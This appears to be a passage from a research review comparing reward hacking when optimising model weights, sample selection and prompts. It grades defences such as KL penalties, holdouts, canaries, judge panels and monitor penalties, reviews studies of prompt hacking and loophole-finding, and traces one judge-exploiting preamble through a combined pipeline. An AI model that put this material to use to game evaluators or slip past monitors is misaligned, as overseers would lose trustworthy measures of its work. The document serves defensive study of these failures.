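- **Established**: an experiment or a simple argument shows that the mechanism works in the new substrate, though it may still fail in particular cases.
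- **Analogous**: a method serves a similar purpose there, but without the same guarantee.
- **Proposed**: the adaptation is worth trying, but there are no results yet.

Wahi pairs defences across the substrates but does not grade each pair. The grades below apply his definitions to the experiments and arguments already described, so "proposed" means that none of those experiments tested the defence in that substrate.

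| Defence | Function | Access required | Weights | Selection | Persistent text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward-model ensemble or judge panel | Improves the evaluator | Several evaluators | Established | Established | Proposed |
| Conformal interval | Improves the evaluator | Human-rated outputs | Proposed | Established | Proposed |
| Adversarially trained reward model | Improves the evaluator | The reward model's weights | Established | Proposed | Proposed |
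| Repair of a known checker fault | Improves the evaluator | The checker's code and good solutions | Established | Established | Established |
| Penalty for monitor alarms | Improves the evaluator | Outputs or activations, and control of the score | Established | Analogous | Proposed |
| Inoculation prompting | Limits what training teaches | Training prompts and weights | Established | None | None |
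| Limit on distance | Restricts behaviour | Weights and log-probabilities, the sample count, or the prompt text | Established (KL penalty) | Established (sample cap) | Analogous (edit budget) |
| Stopping point set by independent ratings | Restricts behaviour | Saved versions or samples, with ratings | Established | Established | Proposed |
| Sealed environment | Restricts behaviour | The environment | Established | Established | Established |
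| Activation steering | Restricts behaviour | Activations | Proposed | Proposed | Proposed |
| Holdout | Preserves evidence | Protected cases | Established | Established | Established |
| Second evaluator | Preserves evidence | Outputs | Established | Established | Established |
| Canary | Preserves evidence | The test suite | Proposed | Proposed | Established |
| Reading the change itself | Preserves evidence | Whatever the optimiser changed | Analogous | Analogous | Established |
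| Acceptance rule | Acts on evidence | Control of deployment | Established | Analogous | Established |

Judge panels get a low grade for prompts because Verga and colleagues tested theirs only on answers that nobody had optimised against it. A team that tries one also has to choose whether the panel reviews proposed edits or the outputs they produce. Reviewing an edit can show whether the text looks sensible, but the team needs a review of the outputs to tell whether the system improved.

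Steering is "proposed" throughout because Meek and colleagues steered a model that no optimiser was changing or selecting from.

Using a monitor to drop flagged candidates during selection can't teach the model to evade the monitor, because the model's weights stay fixed. However, a long search will still find hacks the monitor misses.

Holdouts work for weights, selection and prompts, but they leak in different ways. In training, a holdout may leak when it is used to choose among saved versions of a model, and in selection when it is used to tune the number of samples. In prompt optimisation, a held-out case can end up in the prompt almost word for word. *Prompt Optimization as a State-Space Search Problem* (2025) reports that a search over prompts raised accuracy on a reasoning task from 40% to 80% on the development cases, but only from 20% to 50% on the test cases. The paper attributes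 the smaller gain to overfitting, but the two sets were already 20 points apart before the search, so overfitting accounts for at most ten points of the final 30-point gap.

### Sealed environments, KL penalties and edit budgets

If a team deletes a file of answers and closes every other route to it, an agent can't copy from it, whether the agent's behaviour was optimised by training its weights, selecting among its samples or changing its prompt. The defence carries over in full because it restricts what the environment allows.

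This argument assumes that the environment stays fixed. As Wahi points out, a prompt edit that also gives the agent access to files changes the environment. The team also has to seal the optimisation runs, not just the final test, because a model can memorise answers during training and an optimiser can copy answers from the test cases into a prompt. A sandbox would not have stopped GPT-5.2 from remembering the parameter that one SWE-bench problem did not specify.

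A KL penalty and an edit budget both aim to keep an optimiser near its starting point. The KL penalty limits how far behaviour moves, which also limits how much the proxy gap can grow if scoring errors are bounded. An edit budget limits how much a prompt's text changes, but there is no general way to convert the size of an edit into a KL divergence.

*GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) gives an extreme example. GEPA is a prompt optimiser in which a language model reads records of a system's attempts and rewrites the system's instructions. In one experiment, the researchers had it look for additions that made a model perform worse without contradicting the task. It found a prompt that mixed trivia, such as the fact that honey never spoils, into ordinary instructions. With this prompt, GPT-5 Mini's accuracy on 30 competition mathematics problems fell from 76% to 10%. That drop alone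 implies a KL divergence of at least 0.99 nats, enough for the bound to allow 70% of the worst possible change in the proxy gap. A budget of a few sentences could have allowed this edit.

The guarantee is missing because the budget limits the number of edits to the prompt, not how much the outputs change. Prompt optimisation can have the same bound as training if the team can measure the divergence between outputs under the old and new prompts, and rejects any new prompt whose divergence exceeds a limit.

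Shorter prompts may reduce reward hacking. Singhal, Tambwekar and Maamari (2026), in *PrefPO*, used a language model judge to look for "prompt hacking", where an optimised prompt games the evaluation criteria instead of satisfying them. The judge flagged 85.8% of the prompts from the TextGrad optimiser, which grew to as much as 14.7 times their original length. It flagged 37.2% of those from the researchers' own optimiser, PrefPO, which grew to at most 4.7 times. Hacking was still common with PrefPO, and the two optimisers differ in other ways, so length may not explain the difference.

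### Whether one substrate is safer

It is tempting to rank the substrates by flexibility, with weights as the most dangerous because training can change the most. Wahi gives the condition under which this reasoning holds. Let G(Π) be the largest proxy gap of any policy in a set Π (strictly, the least upper bound). If every policy in set A is also in set B, then

G(A) ≤ G(B)

because any policy that gives A a large gap is available in B too. If training could reproduce the effect of every possible prompt, its worst case would be at least as bad as that of prompting. Someone would have to prove this for the particular model and training method, and a method that adjusts only a small part of the network might not qualify.

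The theorem concerns the worst policy in a set, which a search may never find. In Wahi's example with five outputs, the set of all distributions contains everything that best-of-n can produce. With the first score, optimising over the whole set with a KL penalty of β = 0.05 gives a proxy gap of about 0.53. Best-of-n with 4,096 samples uses a smaller set of policies but has a gap of 0.90, the largest possible. It hacks more here because it optimises the score more strongly.

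A search can also miss good policies. *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization* (2026) describes using GEPA to search for an instruction that would make Qwen3-8B endorse users' actions in the same cases as human respondents. With a budget of about 8,000 evaluations, GEPA never found an instruction that improved on the original, though a better one may exist.

A ranking of substrates would hide differences between optimisers that work on the same substrate, and these can be large. TextGrad and PrefPO both rewrite prompts, yet the judge flagged one more than twice as often as the other.

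### Prompt optimisation and reinforcement learning compared

Agrawal and colleagues compared GEPA with GRPO on six tasks, using Qwen3 8B. The table gives test scores in per cent:

| Task | Original | GRPO | GEPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (questions that need several documents) | 42.3 | 43.3 | 62.3 |
| IFBench (following instructions) | 36.9 | 35.9 | 38.6 |
| HoVer (checking claims) | 35.3 | 38.7 | 52.3 |
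| PUPA (delegating work without revealing private data) | 80.8 | 86.7 | 91.9 |
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 27.3 | 38.0 | 32.0 |
| LiveBench-Math | 48.7 | 51.3 | 52.0 |

GEPA outperformed GRPO on five of the six tasks and scored about six points higher on average across all six. It used between 1,839 and 7,051 attempts per task, while GRPO used 24,000. But GEPA's optimiser also received error messages and failed rubric items, while GRPO received only a number. The result therefore doesn't show whether the advantage came from optimising prompts instead of weights or from learning from written feedback. If the feedback made the difference, it could also help an optimiser find an evaluator's faults.

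A simpler search than GEPA's may work as well. In *Naive Prompt Optimization*, Chang and Chen (2026) had a teacher model repeatedly revise a single prompt instead of keeping a pool of competing candidates. They report equal or better performance with fewer attempts, and a larger advantage with stronger teachers. GRPO did better on some interactive game tasks that were less suited to prompting.

GEPA's results vary with the setting. When Liu, Xia and colleagues started it from a defective prompt in *Reflection in the Dark*, accuracy on school mathematics problems fell from 23.81% to 13.50%. In *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (2026), GEPA raised a DeepSeek model's score on another mathematics test from 85.2% to 90.8%. Part of that gain came from instructions to match the answer key's format, such as giving exact values instead of decimals. Those instructions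 reduced near-misses without necessarily improving the mathematics. Whether that counts as progress depends on whether users need the format.

All of these comparisons measure performance. Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, measured how well different methods find loopholes. They built 72 simulated settings with written rules, such as airline ticketing, where a model proposes strategies and a simulator scores the outcome. When a strategy exploits a loophole, the system adds a rule against it and the search continues. In the 32 historical settings, the researchers removed amendments that real institutions had made to close loopholes. Recall is the percentage of the known fixes, real or planted, for which the method found the corresponding loophole:

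| Method | Historical | Synthetic | Fictional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | 61.3 | 52.0 | 52.1 |
| Best-of-n | 53.8 | 44.2 | 60.6 |
| Evolutionary search (EvoPrompt) | 53.4 | 52.4 | 59.5 |
| Repeated prompting with the new rules | 42.8 | 46.5 | 50.9 |

Reinforcement learning led clearly on the historical rules and evolutionary search led marginally on the synthetic ones. Best-of-n, which makes no lasting change, did best on the fictional ones. Repeated prompting is not prompt optimisation in Wahi's sense, because it adds rules to the prompt without searching for better instructions.

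The same paper reports a 25-fold gap between reinforcement learning and repeated prompting. That figure comes from a single setting about social media engagement, where repeated prompting reached a maximum score of 720. Repeated prompting also had the lowest recall of any method on the historical rules, but its recall differed from reinforcement learning's by a factor of only 1.4. The 25-fold ratio also depends on an arbitrary scale, which gives one point per 1,000 views, with bonuses and penalties for other events. Adding 1,000 points to every strategy's score would preserve the ranking but shrink the gap to 11-fold. In longer training runs on five other settings, the best scores ranged from 328 to 72,000, so averaging such ratios would mean little.

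Liu and colleagues also tried KL penalties in three of the historical settings. Average recall was between 0.67 and 0.73 at every strength, compared with 0.70 without a penalty. This is consistent with the bound on the proxy gap, because a KL penalty mainly limits how often the policy uses a loophole, while recall counts a loophole as found even if only one attempt finds it. The penalty is therefore not a reliable defence for a developer who wants a loophole never to appear.

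The evidence does not support a general ranking of weights, selection and prompts by how much hacking each produces. They differ more consistently in how easily people can inspect and undo a change. *Prompt optimization makes misalignment legible* describes experiments with GEPA on tasks with exploitable rewards, and argues that any hack GEPA learns has to appear in the prompt, probably in plain English. A reviewer can then find the instruction and delete it. This check is not completely reliable, because a reviewer could not tell from the trivia prompt's sentence about honey that accuracy would collapse.

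Prompts can also work on models other than the one they were written for. Agrawal and colleagues optimised prompts for Qwen3 8B, and the same prompts raised GPT-4.1 Mini's average score by nine points. Chang and Chen report similar transfer, especially within a model family. An instruction that exploits a judge might transfer too, so a team that changes models should recheck its old prompts.

### One exploit through a combined pipeline

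Many systems change more than one of weights, selection and prompts. *P2O* (2026) describes a method that alternates between updating weights and searching for prompts with GEPA. The search looks for prompts that help the model solve problems on which all its attempts have failed. The model then learns to give the same answers without the prompt (context distillation). The purpose is legitimate, but a hack that a prompt elicits could enter the weights in the same way.

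Suppose a judge ranks any explanation with a certain stock preamble above all others. The original model writes the preamble in 0.5% of its explanations. An optimiser edits the prompt, the system then picks the best of 16 outputs, and finally the team trains the model on the winners without the prompt:

| Stage | Explanations with the preamble |
|---|---|
| Original model | 0.5% |
| With the new prompt | 10% |
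| Best of 16 with the new prompt | 81% |
| After training on the winners, prompt removed | Up to about 81% |

The last figure assumes that the model imitates its training data closely. Without the new prompt, best-of-16 would have returned the preamble only 7.7% of the time.

Separate limits on each stage would understate the overall change, because KL divergences do not simply add up. If we count only whether the preamble appears, the prompt moves the system by 0.21 nats and selection by another 1.42, but the combined system is 3.84 nats from the original. The best-of-n limit for 16 samples, 1.84 nats, still holds, but only relative to the model with the new prompt.

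The hack is easiest to catch in the prompt edit, because a reviewer can read the new instruction and the team can count how often the preamble appears under the old and new prompts. A holdout would need a second evaluator, since the same judge would also overrate the preamble on unseen cases.

At the selection stage, the team can compare the winners with randomly chosen candidates. If a phrase appears in 10% of candidates but 81% of winners, the judge favours it, and people can check whether the explanations containing it deserve their scores. Choosing each winner from at most four samples would reduce the phrase's share among winners to 34%, which slows the hack but doesn't reveal it.

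Before training, the team can screen the selected outputs with a different evaluator and record which prompt and judge produced them. If it finds the fault later, it can use those records to identify which examples to remove. It should also test the trained model without the prompt, because a test with the prompt cannot show whether the habit has moved into the weights. Once it has, deleting the prompt no longer solves the problem, and the team may have to return to an earlier version of the model. Leaving the prompt in during training might reduce how much of the habit moves into the weights, by the same reasoning as inoculation prompting, but context distillation deliberately removes it.

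Hacking learned in training can also spread to other tasks. In *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, Yudelson and Ivanov trained Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120b on varied hackable coding tasks, and the tendency to hack carried over to withheld tasks with a different structure. The models learned by reinforcement learning rather than by imitating selected outputs, so this is only indirect evidence about the last stage of the pipeline.

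### What three defenders can use

A laboratory with full access can use every defence in the table, and is the only one of the three that can normally act on a hack after it reaches the weights. It can penalise drift, change the reward, read activations and restore an earlier version of the model. It still needs test cases that the people choosing the final model do not control. If its pipeline also includes prompts and selection, it has to test the finished combination as well as each part.

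A team optimising prompts for a hosted model cannot use most of the defences that act on weights or activations. It can still seal the agent's workspace, repair its own checkers, withhold cases, plant canaries and reject bad edits. With an ordinary hosted service, the team has to use optimisation methods that work through calls to the model, which have the benefit of generally producing text that people can read. It cannot use methods that optimise "soft tokens", strings of numbers that take the place of words in a prompt, because these need the model's gradients or parameters, as *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Black-Box Prompt Optimization* (2025) explains. If the provider updates the model, the team has to repeat its tests, since the same prompt may have a different effect.

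An outside evaluator may see only outputs. It cannot seal the developer's training environment or choose a KL penalty, but it can use private cases, a different judge, human reviewers and canaries in its own tests. These defences work even if the evaluator doesn't know whether the developer optimised weights, selection or prompts. The evaluator does need access to the system people actually use, including its prompt and selection procedure. If the developer provides only the underlying model, the evaluator could miss a hack that the prompt introduces or that selection makes common.
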